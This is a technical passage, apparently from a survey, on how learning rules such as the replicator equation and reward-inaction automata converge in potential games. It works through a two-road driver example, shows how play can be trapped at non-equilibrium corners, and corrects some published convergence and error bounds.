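A is always better for driver 2 when driver 3 takes A, and B is always better for driver 1 when driver 3 takes B. In either case, improving moves by drivers 1 and 2 cannot cycle, so we can rank their four combinations from 0 to 3 so that each improving move raises the rank. Adding 4 to the rank whenever drivers 3 and 4 use different roads gives an ordinal potential for the whole game, because a move by driver 3 changes the rank by at most 3.

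If drivers 3 and 4 start at the coin flip, their strategies do not move, so drivers 1 and 2 face the gains in the last column. Driver 1 then wants to share a road with driver 2, and driver 2 wants to avoid driver 1. Under the replicator equation, the strategies of drivers 1 and 2 follow a closed loop forever. No Lyapunov function can keep rising around a loop, so Theorem 4 is false as stated, and replacing φ cannot repair it.

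However, this failure requires drivers 3 and 4 to start with equal probabilities for A. Otherwise, they end up on different roads, and drivers 1 and 2 then settle as well. A weaker theorem, that the average motion settles from almost every starting point, could still be true.

The results on ordinal games are consistent with that. Biggar and Shames (2025), in *Preference graphs*, draw an arrow between any two pure profiles that differ in one player's action, pointing to the profile that player prefers. A game has an ordinal potential exactly when this graph has no cycles. Their survey cites Berger's 2007 proof that fictitious play converges in all such games. They also suggest that the replicator equation converges there, on the grounds that pure equilibria attract, but local attraction doesn't show that solutions starting far away converge.

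The 2022 paper by Biggar and Shames has the strongest relevant theorem. The theorem assumes that no player is ever indifferent between two actions when the others play pure actions. Like Benaïm's approach, it allows solutions to make small jumps at long intervals, and it concerns the sets that such paths can circulate in but never leave. In an ordinal potential game, these sets are exactly the pure equilibria. The loop of drivers 1 and 2 is not such a set, because a tiny jump by driver 3 lets the path leave it.

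Scheduling games need a separate check. Suppose each machine runs its tasks one at a time, either shortest first or longest first, and each task's cost is its completion time. Bournez and Cohen cite a proof that these games have ordinal potentials, but the games can fail to meet their definition when there are ties. Take tasks of sizes 1 and 2 on two identical machines that run the shorter task first. The short task finishes at time 1 on either machine, so its moves must leave φ unchanged, while the long task always finishes sooner alone. Suppose both tasks start on the same machine, the long task moves away, the short one joins it, and both moves are repeated. The tasks are then back where they started after two strict improvements and two indifferent moves, so no ordinal potential exists. The replicator equation still settles, because the short task's strategy never changes and the long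 task moves to the machine that the short task uses less.

Without ties, these scheduling games settle for a different reason, which is that they are dominance-solvable. If the machines have different speeds and run short tasks first, the shortest task finishes earliest on the fastest machine, whatever the other tasks do. Once the shortest task is on that machine, the next shortest has a best machine, and so on. The replicator equation converges in all dominance-solvable games.

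### Dominance-solvable, supermodular and weakly acyclic games

A game is dominance-solvable if deleting strictly dominated actions, round after round, leaves a single profile. Action k strictly dominates action j if k always earns more, by at least some δ > 0. Under the replicator equation, log(q_j/q_k) then falls at a rate of at least δ, so the probability q_j goes to 0. Once the actions deleted in one round have probabilities close to 0, the same argument applies to those deleted in the next, with a slightly smaller margin. Every solution that starts with positive probability on all actions therefore converges to the remaining profile.

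In a supermodular game, each player's actions have an order, and higher actions become more attractive when the others play higher ones. Bank runs are a standard example. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1990 that such a game has a smallest and a largest pure equilibrium, and that repeatedly deleting dominated actions removes every action outside the range between them. Solutions of the replicator equation therefore end up in that range, and they converge if the two equilibria coincide. A two-player supermodular game in which no player is ever indifferent has an ordinal potential if one player has at most three actions or both have at most four. Improving moves can cycle in larger games, as in Berger's four-by-five example, which Biggar and Shames reproduce.

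Weakly acyclic games guarantee less, because only some sequences of moves need to lead to a pure equilibrium and others may cycle. Some definitions, such as the one in Chasparis's work on noisy payoffs, allow any improving move. Biggar and Shames follow Peyton Young's original definition, which allows only best responses and so covers fewer games. Biggar and Shames's theorem on paths with small jumps extends to weakly acyclic games. But Foster and Young found a weakly acyclic game with nine actions per player in which fictitious play, from some starting points, cycles through 18 profiles forever. A random rule that keeps experimenting may escape such a cycle, so a rule for this class should not rely on its mean ODE alone.

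### Games that almost have a potential

An engineer's model of a road network or wind farm is never exact, so the potential is not exact either. Suppose each player's payoff differences are within δ of those in some exact potential game. Write S_i for the standard deviation of player i's payoffs across i's own actions. The variance calculation then gives

dΦ/dt ≥ Σ_i S_i(S_i − δ/2).

For two players and δ = 0.02, Φ still rises wherever either S_i exceeds about 0.012. In the two-road game, S_i is 0.033 at (0.6, 0.4), so Φ still rises there. A small modelling error can therefore keep Φ from rising only where the players are close to indifferent among the actions they use.

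Games further from having a potential are harder to analyse. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, split a game into a potential part and a harmonic part, in which the replicator equation keeps returning near its starting point. They measure how close the game is to having a potential and compare this with simulated learning. Convergence was rare below 0.4 on their scale and usual above 0.6. The average score of randomly generated games fell as they added players or actions, so a large game without special structure is a poor candidate for convergence. First-price and second-price auctions, where learning converged, scored much higher than all-pay auctions with complete information, where it did not. The scale is useful for screening games before simulating them, but a high score does not prove that learning will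 converge in a particular game.

The main guarantees compare as follows:

| Class of game | Rule | Guarantee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any finite game without ties | Replicator equation | Pure equilibria attract nearby solutions | Biggar and Shames, 2022 |
| Exact or weighted potential, including congestion games | Replicator equation, the mean ODE of reward-inaction | Potential rises until the solution reaches a rest point; Nash if all actions start in play | Bournez and Cohen, with the variance formula above |
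| Linear load balancing | Reward-inaction, one task updating per round | Expected cost potential never rises | Cohen |
| Potential | Penalty-regulated rule | Play settles near logit equilibria | Coucheney and colleagues |
| Potential | Exponential weights with decreasing rates | Almost-sure convergence to Nash equilibria | *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* |
| Potential, all payoffs visible | Regularised leader rules with a small learning rate | Potential never falls, but equilibrium can take exponentially long | Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026 |
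| Potential, own noisy cost visible | Frank–Wolfe variant | Convergence to Nash equilibrium with low regret | *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* |
| Almost every weighted potential game | Continuous best response | Pure equilibrium from almost every start | *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* |
| Congestion with a continuum of players | Approximate replicator rules | Strategies converge to the set of equilibria | Krichene and colleagues |
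| Ordinal potential | Fictitious play | Convergence to equilibrium | Berger, in the survey by Biggar and Shames, 2025 |
| Ordinal potential or weakly acyclic, without ties | Replicator equation with small jumps | Only pure equilibria are inescapable; some exact solutions can cycle | Biggar and Shames, 2022, with the four-driver example above |
| Dominance-solvable | Replicator equation | Convergence if all actions start in play | Biggar and Shames, 2025 |
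| Close to potential | Simulated low-regret rules | Convergence usual above 0.6 on the scale, rare below 0.4 | Bichler and colleagues, 2025 |

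## Finding where the process ends after a long time

In a potential game the mean ODE settles, but this does not show where the drivers end up, because the random strategies stay close to its solution only over a time interval fixed in advance. Kushner and Shwartz give the example of the path max(0, t − 1/b), which is zero on any fixed interval once b is small enough, but grows without limit over time for each b. Weak convergence lets b shrink before time grows, whereas somebody who runs a learning rule picks one b and then waits.

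### What late times require

Kushner and Shwartz study late times by restarting the clock at a time t_b that goes to infinity as b goes to 0. They also require the process's values at all times and for all small b to form a tight family, meaning that one bounded set contains each of them with probability near 1. The runaway path violates this condition. When it holds, every limit of the restarted process solves the ODE. If the ODE also has a single rest point that attracts all solutions, the limit stays at that point. This is because the process was somewhere in the bounded set T units of time earlier and has since followed the ODE towards the rest point, and T can be as long as one likes.

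Strategies are probabilities, so learning rules satisfy the tightness condition automatically. The condition that the ODE has a single rest point fails in the two-road game, which has five, and solutions that start close to the diagonal x = y or to a bad corner can take arbitrarily long to get near a stable one. The argument then shows only that every limit is a solution of the ODE that extends over all time, past and future. Such a solution can stay at any of the five points or travel from the coin flip to (1, 0). This kind of move does occur at late times. If the drivers start at the coin flip, noise of size √b has to grow at rate 1/6 before they separate, which takes roughly 15 units of ODE time at b = 0.01 and 29 units at b = 0.0001, so the drivers are still halfway through the move if the clock is restarted at those times.

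### How a corner traps reward-inaction

Suppose both drivers start at 1/2 and both happen to take road A. Each gets 1/3, so reward-inaction multiplies each driver's probability of road B by 1 − b/3. After k shared mornings on A that probability is ½(1 − b/3)^k. The probability that both drivers take A on every morning, forever, is therefore

P = ∏ [1 − ½(1 − b/3)^k]², with the product over k = 0, 1, 2, …

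This infinite product is positive, even though every factor is below 1, because the terms subtracted from 1 form a geometric series with a finite sum. At b = 0.9, the factors for one driver are 0.5, 0.65, 0.755, 0.829 and so on. Their product is 0.134, and squaring it gives P ≈ 0.018. At b = 0.1, P is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. For small b, P is close to 0.9·exp(−3.5/b).

P is only a lower bound on the probability of ending at (1, 1), because the drivers can also get stuck there after trying road B for a while. P also depends on where the drivers start. If they start at (0.99, 0.99), the probability that neither ever takes B is about 55% at b = 0.1 and 0.24% at b = 0.01.

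We can explain these numbers by following the effects of a single trip on road B. Near (1, 1), a driver who takes B is alone there and gets 2/3, which raises the probability of B by about 2b/3. Every later trip on A multiplies this increment by 1 − b/3, so over all later mornings the increment produces on average (2b/3)/(b/3) = 2 further trips on B. Each of those produces two more on average, so the use of B usually keeps growing and the driver leaves the corner. But the chain of trips that starts from a single trip on B dies out by chance about one time in five, and if all the chains die out, the driver is stuck at the corner. Near the strict equilibrium (1, 0), a driver gets 1/3 for a stray trip and 2/3 for the usual one. A stray trip therefore leads on average to half a further trip, and for small b the chains almost always die out.

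The process can get trapped at a non-equilibrium corner only if the payoff there is above 0. If a designer rescales the payoffs so that sharing a road gives 0, the probabilities don't change on mornings when the drivers share a road, and one of them eventually takes the other road. Rescaling helps less in larger games, because non-equilibrium corners often give more than the lowest payoff. In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players can get stuck cooperating for a payoff of 0.5 each, although either would get 0.8 by defecting.

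Chasparis (2017) proved in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* that, in every finite game with positive payoffs, players who use the plain rule with a constant step eventually repeat one pure profile forever, with probability 1. An action that has just earned r is played again in the next round with probability at least b·r, so the chance of repeating the current profile forever never falls below some positive number, and the players get infinitely many tries. The random process therefore converges even in games where the mean ODE cycles, but the profile it reaches may not be an equilibrium.

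### The disputed convergence theorem

Sastry and colleagues claimed that their algorithm never converges to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Bournez and Cohen are right to dispute this, but the claim can fail in two ways that need different remedies.

The process can end in the wrong place if it starts on a face, where some action has probability 0. Suppose a third road C always gives a payoff of 1, and both drivers start with probability 0 on it. Reward-inaction never raises a probability from 0, so one driver settles on A, the other settles on B, and neither ever tries C. The ODE also leads to the wrong place, so a smaller b does not help. The players can easily avoid this by starting with a positive probability on every action. Bournez and Cohen mostly argue from this case.

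The other is noise at a fixed b. If a solution of the ODE starts with every action in play and converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. The random process can still lock into a bad corner from the same start, as the product above shows. Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer point out this gap in *Perturbed Learning Automata in Potential Games* (2011), writing that the earlier weak-convergence analysis overlooked unstable points on the boundary.

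A smaller b does help against noise. Suppose the ODE solution leads to (1, 0), as it does from (0.6, 0.4). Let z and w be the probabilities that the first and second driver take the wrong road. While both are below 1/2, each driver's usual road is the better one, so the expected change in z + w is never positive. A nonnegative quantity that never rises in expectation reaches a level c with probability at most its current value divided by c. If z and w are both 0.005, the probability that either ever reaches 1/2 is at most 0.01/0.5, or 2%. By weak convergence, z and w become that small within a fixed time with probability approaching 1 as b goes to 0. If they then stay below 1/2, the drivers must lock at (1, 0), the only corner in that region. Waiting until z and w are even smaller lowers the 2% bound to any desired level.

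The same argument works near any strict equilibrium, so the order of the limits does not matter if the solution converges to one. The claim of Sastry and colleagues is false for every fixed b, but it holds in the limit as b goes to zero for starting points from which the solution converges to a strict equilibrium.

Starting from even odds at b = 0.1, the chance is 6 in 10^16, which a designer could ignore. The danger is greater when the game changes. After 1,000 mornings alone on road A at b = 0.1, a driver's probability of taking B has shrunk by a factor of about 10^30. If road A then closes, the driver in effect never finds out that B is better. The main reason to use a constant step is that it lets the driver adapt, but the driver loses that ability unless something keeps every action's probability well above zero.

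### Repairs at a constant step, and their price

In the perturbed rule of Bournez and Cohen, a driver applies reward-inaction with probability α and otherwise moves by b² towards a randomly chosen road. Near (1, 1), write z for the first driver's probability of taking B. On mornings when both drivers take A, reward-inaction lowers z by αbz/3 on average, and the random push raises it by about (1 − α)b²/2. The two balance at

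z = 3(1 − α)b/(2α),

which is 0.017 for α = 0.9 and b = 0.1. So the driver still tries road B about once in 60 mornings, and most tries start a snowball. Averaging over the tries as well gives dz/dt ≈ αz/3 + (1 − α)b/2. The deviation therefore starts from a level proportional to b and grows exponentially, and the drivers need a time of order log(1/b) to leave the corner.

At the strict equilibrium (1, 0), the push moves the drivers away. Near this point, dz/dt ≈ −αz/3 + (1 − α)b/2, which is zero at the same value, z ≈ 0.017, so each driver keeps taking the wrong road on about 1.7% of mornings. This residual exploration is proportional to b, so it falls to about 0.17% at b = 0.01.

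Chasparis and colleagues perturb the choice instead of the update. With probability ζ the player picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise draws from the stored strategy, which follows plain reward-inaction. Their ζ depends only on the player's own strategy. It is 0 while the largest probability m is below a threshold β close to 1, and above the threshold it is λ(m − β)²/(1 − β)², which rises to λ at a corner. Near a corner a driver then takes the rarer road with probability of about z + λ/2. At (1, 0) that road pays 1/3 and the usual road pays 2/3, so the average motion of z is

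(z + λ/2)/3 − 2z/3,

which is zero at z = λ/2. At (1, 1) the rarer road pays 2/3, and the motion is 2(z + λ/2)/3 − z/3, which is positive for every z ≥ 0. The corner is no longer a rest point and has none nearby. In general, Chasparis and colleagues prove that for small λ every strict equilibrium keeps a rest point close to it, while corners that are not equilibria keep none. If β is close enough to 1, mixed equilibria stay exactly where they were, because the perturbation is switched off there.

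The repairs compare as follows in the two-road game:

| Rule | Setting | Trips on the wrong road, per driver, near a strict equilibrium | As b → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward-inaction | b = 0.1 | 0 in the long run, but drivers can lock on the same road | chance of the trap goes to 0 from most starts |
| Random push in the update | α = 0.9, b = 0.1 | 1.7% | goes to 0 |
| Random choice near corners | λ = 0.01 | about 1% | stays |
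| Penalty-regulated | T = 0.1 | 4.6% | stays |

The random push looks best in this table, but its exploration depends on the step size b. Shrinking b to reduce noise also makes the players slower to notice that the game has changed. With a fixed λ, the rate of exploration doesn't depend on b, which is probably worth the constant 1% in a system that has to keep adapting.

### Corners when the steps shrink

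Decreasing the steps does not by itself remove the trap. Suppose the step in round k is 1/k and a player keeps getting the payoff R at a corner. The probability of trying another action then falls like k^(−R), and the sum of these probabilities over all rounds is finite only if R > 1. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the sum is infinite, so the player always eventually tries another action and cannot be trapped in this way. With the larger steps k^(−0.6), the probability falls like exp(−2.5·R·k^0.4). The sum is then finite for every positive R, so the players can be trapped. Multiplying the steps by a constant c has the same effect as multiplying the payoffs by c. Steps of 4/k can therefore trap the two drivers on a shared road, where cR is 4/3.

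Chasparis and colleagues prove a version of this result for steps of 1/(k^ν + 1), with ν above 1/2 and at most 1. If every payoff exceeds 1, the probability that the players repeat the same profile forever is bounded away from zero, whatever the start. In their example, the Typewriter Game, two players get 4 each if both choose A, 3 each if both choose B, and 2 each otherwise. When they simulated the plain rule with ν = 0.78, the players settled on different actions, which is not an equilibrium. With their perturbation (λ = 0.001, β = 0.995), the ODE solution starting from the same kind of corner leads to the equilibrium where both choose B.

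The standard theorems that rule out convergence to unstable points don't apply at corners. They need noise that keeps pushing the process off the point in an unstable direction, but near a corner the noise fades along with the probability of the rare action. Hopkins and Posch (2005), in *Attainability of boundary points under reinforcement learning*, make this point and give a different treatment for the reinforcement model of Ido Erev and Alvin Roth. In that model a player adds up the payoffs each action has earned and chooses actions in proportion to the totals. The step size is therefore roughly 1 divided by the player's total payoff so far.

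If both drivers use this model, start with a total of 1 for each road, and keep taking road A, then after k mornings each driver's total for A is 1 + k/3 and the probability of taking B is 1/(2 + k/3). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so the driver eventually takes B again. Road B then gives twice the payoff per trip that A does, and its total grows roughly like k² while A's grows like k. Hopkins and Posch prove more generally that the model converges with probability zero to rest points that are unstable under the adjusted replicator equation, which divides each player's velocity by that player's average payoff. For two players, these are the rest points that are linearly unstable under the ordinary replicator equation.

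This model needs no perturbation, so the drivers can converge exactly to a strict equilibrium, but they learn slowly, as always happens when steps shrink like 1/k. Chasparis and colleagues instead accept a small permanent error, and prove that in potential games the process converges with probability 1 to a small neighbourhood of the Nash equilibria. *Nonconvergence to saddle boundary points under perturbed reinforcement learning* (2015) covers the exclusion of bad corners in more detail.

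They also give a condition under which the players cannot settle at a mixed equilibrium. When both players update at once, the expected change in the potential includes the product term discussed earlier, and this term must be positive near the mixed equilibrium. For two players with two actions and a common payoff d_jk, it has the sign of

(d₁₁ − d₁₂ − d₂₁ + d₂₂)·(d₁₁² − d₁₂² − d₂₁² + d₂₂²).

In the two-road game both factors are −2/3, so their product is positive. At the coin flip, the drivers' expected payoff rises by b²/36 per round even though the ODE is at rest, which rules out the coin flip as a limit. Chasparis and colleagues warn that the condition can be hard to check in many games.

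### Long-run distributions

A perturbed rule with a constant step never comes to rest. Its invariant distribution, a probability distribution over strategy profiles that one more round of play leaves unchanged, describes how much time it spends in each part of the strategy space in the long run. Plain reward-inaction has many invariant distributions, at least one for each corner, because a process that starts at a corner stays there. Where the process ends therefore depends on its starting point and on chance.

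The perturbed rule of Bournez and Cohen has only one long-run distribution. They infer this kind of regularity from a definition under which a perturbed process can reach every nearby region in a single round. Their rule doesn't satisfy that definition if payoffs take finitely many values, because it then has only finitely many possible moves per round. The result can be proved another way. Suppose two copies of the process start from different points and use the same random numbers. In some rounds, every driver who updates receives a random push that doesn't depend on the strategies, and identical pushes bring the copies closer together. A long run of such rounds brings them very close. From then on, the chance that they choose differently is proportional to the gap between them, and the gap keeps shrinking as long as they choose alike and payoffs are positive. The copies therefore have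 a positive chance of agreeing forever, and if they do choose differently, later pushes can bring them close again. Both copies therefore have the same long-run distribution.

This uniqueness contradicts another remark by Bournez and Cohen, that after some time the perturbed process will probably stay near some Nash equilibrium forever. In the two-road game, a process with one long-run distribution must keep returning to both strict equilibria, so it leaves each of them infinitely often, although an enormous number of mornings may pass between departures.

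The Kushner–Shwartz argument gives the limit of the invariant distributions as b goes to 0. A process that starts from its invariant distribution has the same distribution at all times, so the ODE leaves the limit distribution unchanged. In a potential game, the limit puts all its weight on rest points, because weight anywhere else would make the expected potential rise. *Asymptotic Stability and Equilibrium Selection in Quasi-Feller Systems with Minimal Moment Conditions* (2026) proves a general result of this type for constant-step algorithms, and also uses the interaction of drift and persistent variance to exclude unstable equilibria. Plain reward-inaction has no variance left at a corner, so a designer cannot rely on such a result without adding a perturbation. Even then, the exclusion holds only in the limit, and at any fixed b the process still spends a small share of its time near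 the bad corners.

When noise persists around an attracting rest point, the invariant distribution is concentrated close to that point. Chen, Mou and Maguluri (2021) illustrate its spread in *Stationary Behavior of Constant Stepsize SGD Type Algorithms* with the recursion X → (1 − b)X + b·W, where W is a fresh standard normal number in each round. After many rounds, X is normal with mean 0 and variance b/(2 − b), so its typical distance from the rest point is about √(b/2). They prove the same √b scaling for several classes of algorithms with one attracting solution, and find by simulation that it can fail outside them. A linear approximation suggests that the scaling also holds near the logit equilibria of the penalty-regulated rule. At T = 0.1, the first driver's probability of road A near (0.954, 0.046) has a standard deviation of about 0.19·√b, or 0.019 at b = 0.01. Reducing b narrows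 the distribution but leaves its centre at 0.954.

### How noise enters

Whether persistent noise can hold players at a bad corner depends on where it enters the learning rule. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, study players who keep a score for each action, add noisy payoffs to all the scores, and choose by a smoothed best response such as the logit rule. With the logit rule and no noise, the strategies follow the replicator equation. They prove that, with noise, each player in any finite game comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite time. The only possible limits are pure Nash equilibria, so the process cannot converge in a game that has none. Play that starts close enough to a profile stays near it and converges to it, with probability as close to 1 as desired, exactly when the profile is a strict equilibrium.

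These players leave bad corners because they observe a noisy payoff for both roads. Near (1, 1), the score of road B gains on that of road A at a rate of 1/3, however rarely the driver takes B. The noise in the difference of the scores grows only like √t, so the drift eventually exceeds it. A driver who uses reward-inaction learns about B only by taking it, and the noise acts directly on the probabilities. If z is the probability of B, then near (1, 1) log z falls on average once z is below about 0.27b, even though z itself rises on average. Cauvin and colleagues point to an older model of imitation in which noise also acts directly on population shares and every pure profile becomes stable if the noise is strong enough.

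*Robust equilibria in continuous games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies a rule that is closer to fully distributed. Players use constant steps and may see only their own realised payoffs, from which they estimate the direction of improvement by trying small random changes. Equilibria that remain equilibria after any small change to the game, which include strict equilibria, are then stable and attracting with high probability. With entropic regularisation, which gives the logit rule, convergence is geometric. These guarantees are local, so a designer cannot use them to predict which of several strict equilibria the players will reach.

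Noise also spreads out play around a mixed equilibrium. In the simulations of *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025), play in a strongly monotone game, where the players' incentives pull them towards a single equilibrium, concentrated near that equilibrium. It concentrated more tightly when the step size was smaller and the noise weaker. In a finite zero-sum game, play collected near the corners of the strategy space for every combination of step size and noise tested.

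### Rare switches between equilibria

When the perturbation is very small, a process with several strict equilibria stays at one corner for a long time, then jumps to another. Chasparis proves a theorem that makes this precise for constant step sizes. Each player makes a uniformly random choice with probability λ and otherwise follows the unperturbed rule. As λ goes to 0, the invariant distribution converges weakly to one that puts all its weight on corners, and a finite Markov chain determines the weights. Each step of the chain starts at a corner, where a single player makes one random choice, and then all players follow the unperturbed rule until play settles at a corner again. The theorem requires positive payoffs, but the game need not have a potential function.

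At a fixed b, corners that are not equilibria keep some weight. From (1, 0), let the first driver tremble onto road B. At b = 0.9, the driver then has a chance of at least 4% of taking B forever, which leaves both drivers on the same road. For small b the chance is tiny. A large-deviation estimate finds it by solving

(1 − z)·exp(−p·r·z) + z·exp(p·r′·(1 − z)) = 1

for the positive p at each z, where r is the payoff of the usual road and r′ that of the other. The integral of p from z = 0 to z = 1 is the exponent. With r = 2/3 and r′ = 1/3 it is about 2.95, so a tremble leads to a switch with a probability of roughly exp(−2.95/b), or 10^(−13) at b = 0.1. With λ = 0.01 the drivers make one such tremble in about 100 mornings, and a switch takes on the order of 10^15 mornings.

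In the two-road game the two strict equilibria get equal weight by symmetry, but in the Typewriter Game one can get more long-run weight than the other. With the game's payoffs divided by 5, to give 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the exponent is about 2.46 for leaving the better equilibrium and 1.66 for leaving the worse one. At b = 0.1 the process therefore spends thousands of times as long at the better equilibrium. But if it starts at the worse one, with λ = 0.01, it takes more than a billion rounds to leave. For most engineered systems the starting point therefore matters more than the long-run weights, and a designer who wants the better equilibrium should choose the starting point accordingly or use a larger b at first.

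The same approach applies outside games. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024) uses large deviations to describe how likely the algorithm, run with a constant step size, is to move between sets of critical points. It then uses these likelihoods to find the weight of each set in the long-run distribution.

The equilibrium that is played most in the long run also depends on how the players explore. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (2018) adds a running average of past payoffs to the perturbed rule and proves that, in coordination games, the limiting distribution puts probability only on pure Nash equilibria. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) proves a weaker result for non-zero-sum games with noisy payoffs, that the limiting distribution puts probability only on pure profiles.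 *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) studies players who test their beliefs over long epochs and explore at a rate that depends on how well they are doing. In its simplest case, the states that persist as testing errors vanish are the approximate equilibria that give the worst-off player the most. A designer can therefore influence which equilibrium is selected through the exploration rule, provided the players have time for the rare switches that selection requires.

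## Choosing the step size and bounding the time to equilibrium

Weak convergence guarantees that play follows the mean ODE when b is small enough, but it doesn't determine how small b must be or how many rounds are needed to reach equilibrium. Finding both requires an explicit bound on the distance between the random strategies and the ODE solution. In potential games, one can instead track the potential directly, without using the ODE.

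### How far one run can stray from the ODE

Write one round of the rule as

Q(k+1) = Q(k) + b·G(Q(k)) + b·R(k),

where R(k) is the noise, which has mean zero given the past. Let e_k be the distance between Q(k) and the ODE solution X(kb), measured as the largest gap in any one probability. Suppose play lasts for T units of ODE time, or n = T/b rounds.

The rule moves with the velocity at Q(k), while the ODE moves with the velocity at X(kb). If velocities at two profiles differ by at most Λ times the distance between them, this mismatch adds at most Λ·b·e_k in round k. The ODE also changes its velocity slightly during a round, which adds a term of order b² per round, or at most C·T·b in total for some constant C. (The random push in the perturbed rule only makes C larger.) Finally, the noise adds b·S_k, where S_k = R(0) + … + R(k−1). Together,

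e_k ≤ Λ·b·(e_0 + … + e_{k−1}) + C·T·b + b·max|S_j|.

Gronwall's inequality solves this kind of recursion. Existing errors grow at most at rate Λ, like a debt with compound interest, so

e_k ≤ e^{ΛT}·(C·T·b + b·max|S_j|).

It remains to bound the noise. The sums S_k form a martingale, and if no single step exceeds M in size, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives

P(max|S_j| ≥ λ) ≤ 2·exp(−λ²/(2nM²)), with the maximum over the first n rounds.

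The n in the exponent is there because a sum of n independent steps typically has a size of about √n. Since n = T/b, the term b·max|S_j| is of order √(bT). With d probabilities to track, the error exceeds

e^{ΛT}·(M·√(2Tb·ln(2d/p)) + C·T·b)

with probability at most p. For small b the square root dominates, so cutting the error in half requires a b four times smaller.

Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, proved a bound of this kind for populations. Each player position has N individuals, and only one individual at a time may change strategy, so the population shares move in steps of 1/N, which corresponds to b. For large N, the probability of deviating from the deterministic path by ε or more within time T is at most 2m·exp(−ε²cN), where m is the number of independent shares and c is proportional to e^{−2ΛT}/T. For a fixed probability,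 ε shrinks like 1/√N, as in the calculation above.

For the two-road game, Λ is 1/3. The noise in one driver's probability always lies in an interval of length 2/3, so we can take M = 1/3. If the drivers start at (0.6, 0.4), the ODE needs T = 13.9 units of time to reach (0.95, 0.05). Then e^{ΛT} is about 102, and the bound at p = 5% is about 376·√b. For the bound to guarantee an error below 0.05, b has to be about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, and the drivers need almost 800 million mornings.

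That is far too pessimistic, because Gronwall's inequality allows errors to grow at the maximum rate the whole time. Along this solution, a small deviation only about doubles before it shrinks. In a linear approximation, the standard deviation of the first driver's probability peaks at about 0.8·√b. With b = 0.001, most runs therefore stay within 0.05 of the solution, and they take about 14,000 mornings. The explicit bound shows how the error depends on b, but a designer who used it to choose b would waste nearly all of the players' time.

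The bound's exponential form also helps estimate how long play stays near an attracting rest point. The ODE keeps bringing play back towards that point, so the bound can be applied to one unit of time after another without the factor e^{ΛT} building up. The chance of escaping during t units is then at most about t times the tiny chance for one unit. Benaïm and Weibull use this to show that the expected time before a population leaves an attractor's neighbourhood grows exponentially in N.

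### An error of order √b, not b

In *Stochastic Learning of Equilibria in Games*, Bournez and Cohen claim a much better bound for fully distributed rules. According to their Theorem 2, with high probability

|Q(k) − X(kb)| ≤ b·e^{Λkb}·(A + b·B),

where A and B depend on neither b nor k. The error would then be of order b. If that were true, a b ten times smaller would give ten times the accuracy, instead of about three times.

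The proof follows the same steps as above but goes wrong at the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. Bournez and Cohen add up the probabilities that each partial sum exceeds λ, and the term for the sum of k + 1 steps is 2·exp(−λ²/(2(k+1)M²)). They then drop the factor k + 1, replacing every term by 2·exp(−λ²/(2M²)). This makes the terms smaller, so the result is no longer an upper bound.

For a thousand tosses of a fair coin, counting +1 for heads and −1 for tails, the mistaken formula with λ = 5 gives a probability below 1% that any partial sum reaches 5 in absolute value. The true probability is at least about 87%, because the final sum alone is more than 5 away from zero that often.

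With the factor restored, λ must be of order √(n·ln n) instead of a constant. Since n = T/b, the error b·λ is of order √b, up to a logarithm. This matches the two-road game, where the accumulated noise falls only tenfold, from 0.08 to 0.008, when b falls a hundredfold.

The correction changes the recommended step size and the number of rounds. Let T(ε) be the time that the ODE needs to get within ε of an equilibrium. To bring the random process within 2ε, Bournez and Cohen's Theorem 3 takes b of order ε·e^{−ΛT(ε)}. Ignoring logarithms, the corrected calculation compares with theirs as follows:

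| | Claimed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Error after time T | b·e^{ΛT} | √(bT)·e^{ΛT} |
| Step size b | ε·e^{−ΛT(ε)} | ε²·e^{−2ΛT(ε)}/T(ε) |
| Number of rounds | T(ε)·e^{ΛT(ε)}/ε | T(ε)²·e^{2ΛT(ε)}/ε² |

If the ODE approaches the equilibrium at rate δ, then T(ε) is about (1/δ)·ln(1/ε), and e^{ΛT(ε)} is a power of 1/ε. Both versions of the bound on the number of rounds are then polynomial in 1/ε, so Bournez and Cohen's qualitative conclusion still holds. In the two-road game both Λ and δ are 1/3, and the bound rises from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε⁴, apart from logarithms.

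The average over many runs, unlike a single run, has an error of order b. In each round, the noise has mean zero, so it affects the average only through the curvature of the ODE's solutions. That effect is of order b² per round and adds up to order b over 1/b rounds. Gast and Allmeier (2024) state in *The bias of constant step size stochastic approximation (via Stein's method)* that a single iterate is off by order √b, while the long-run average of the iterates is off by V·b plus terms of order b², where V is a constant. The proof is in Allmeier and Gast (2024), *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise*.

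The leading error is proportional to the step size b, so it can be cancelled by running the rule once with b and once with 2b, then subtracting the second average from twice the first. Only terms of order b² remain. The theorem requires smooth dynamics and an ODE with one exponentially stable rest point that attracts every solution, and a penalty-regulated rule with a large enough T can satisfy these conditions. The extrapolation is more useful for computing a logit equilibrium than for real drivers, because it corrects the average and leaves the strategies they use each morning unchanged.

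### Fluctuations around a rest point

The fluctuation limit leads to the same √b without any inequality. Kushner and Shwartz take a rest point θ of the mean ODE, divide the error Q(k) − θ by √b, and draw the result as a path in ODE time. As b goes to 0, the path converges weakly to an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the solution of

dU = −R·U dt + dW.

Here −R is the linear approximation of G near θ, and W is Brownian motion with the covariance of the noise in one round. The first term pulls U toward zero in proportion to its size, while the second keeps perturbing it. The square root is the right scale because any other power of b would make one of the two terms vanish or blow up in the limit.

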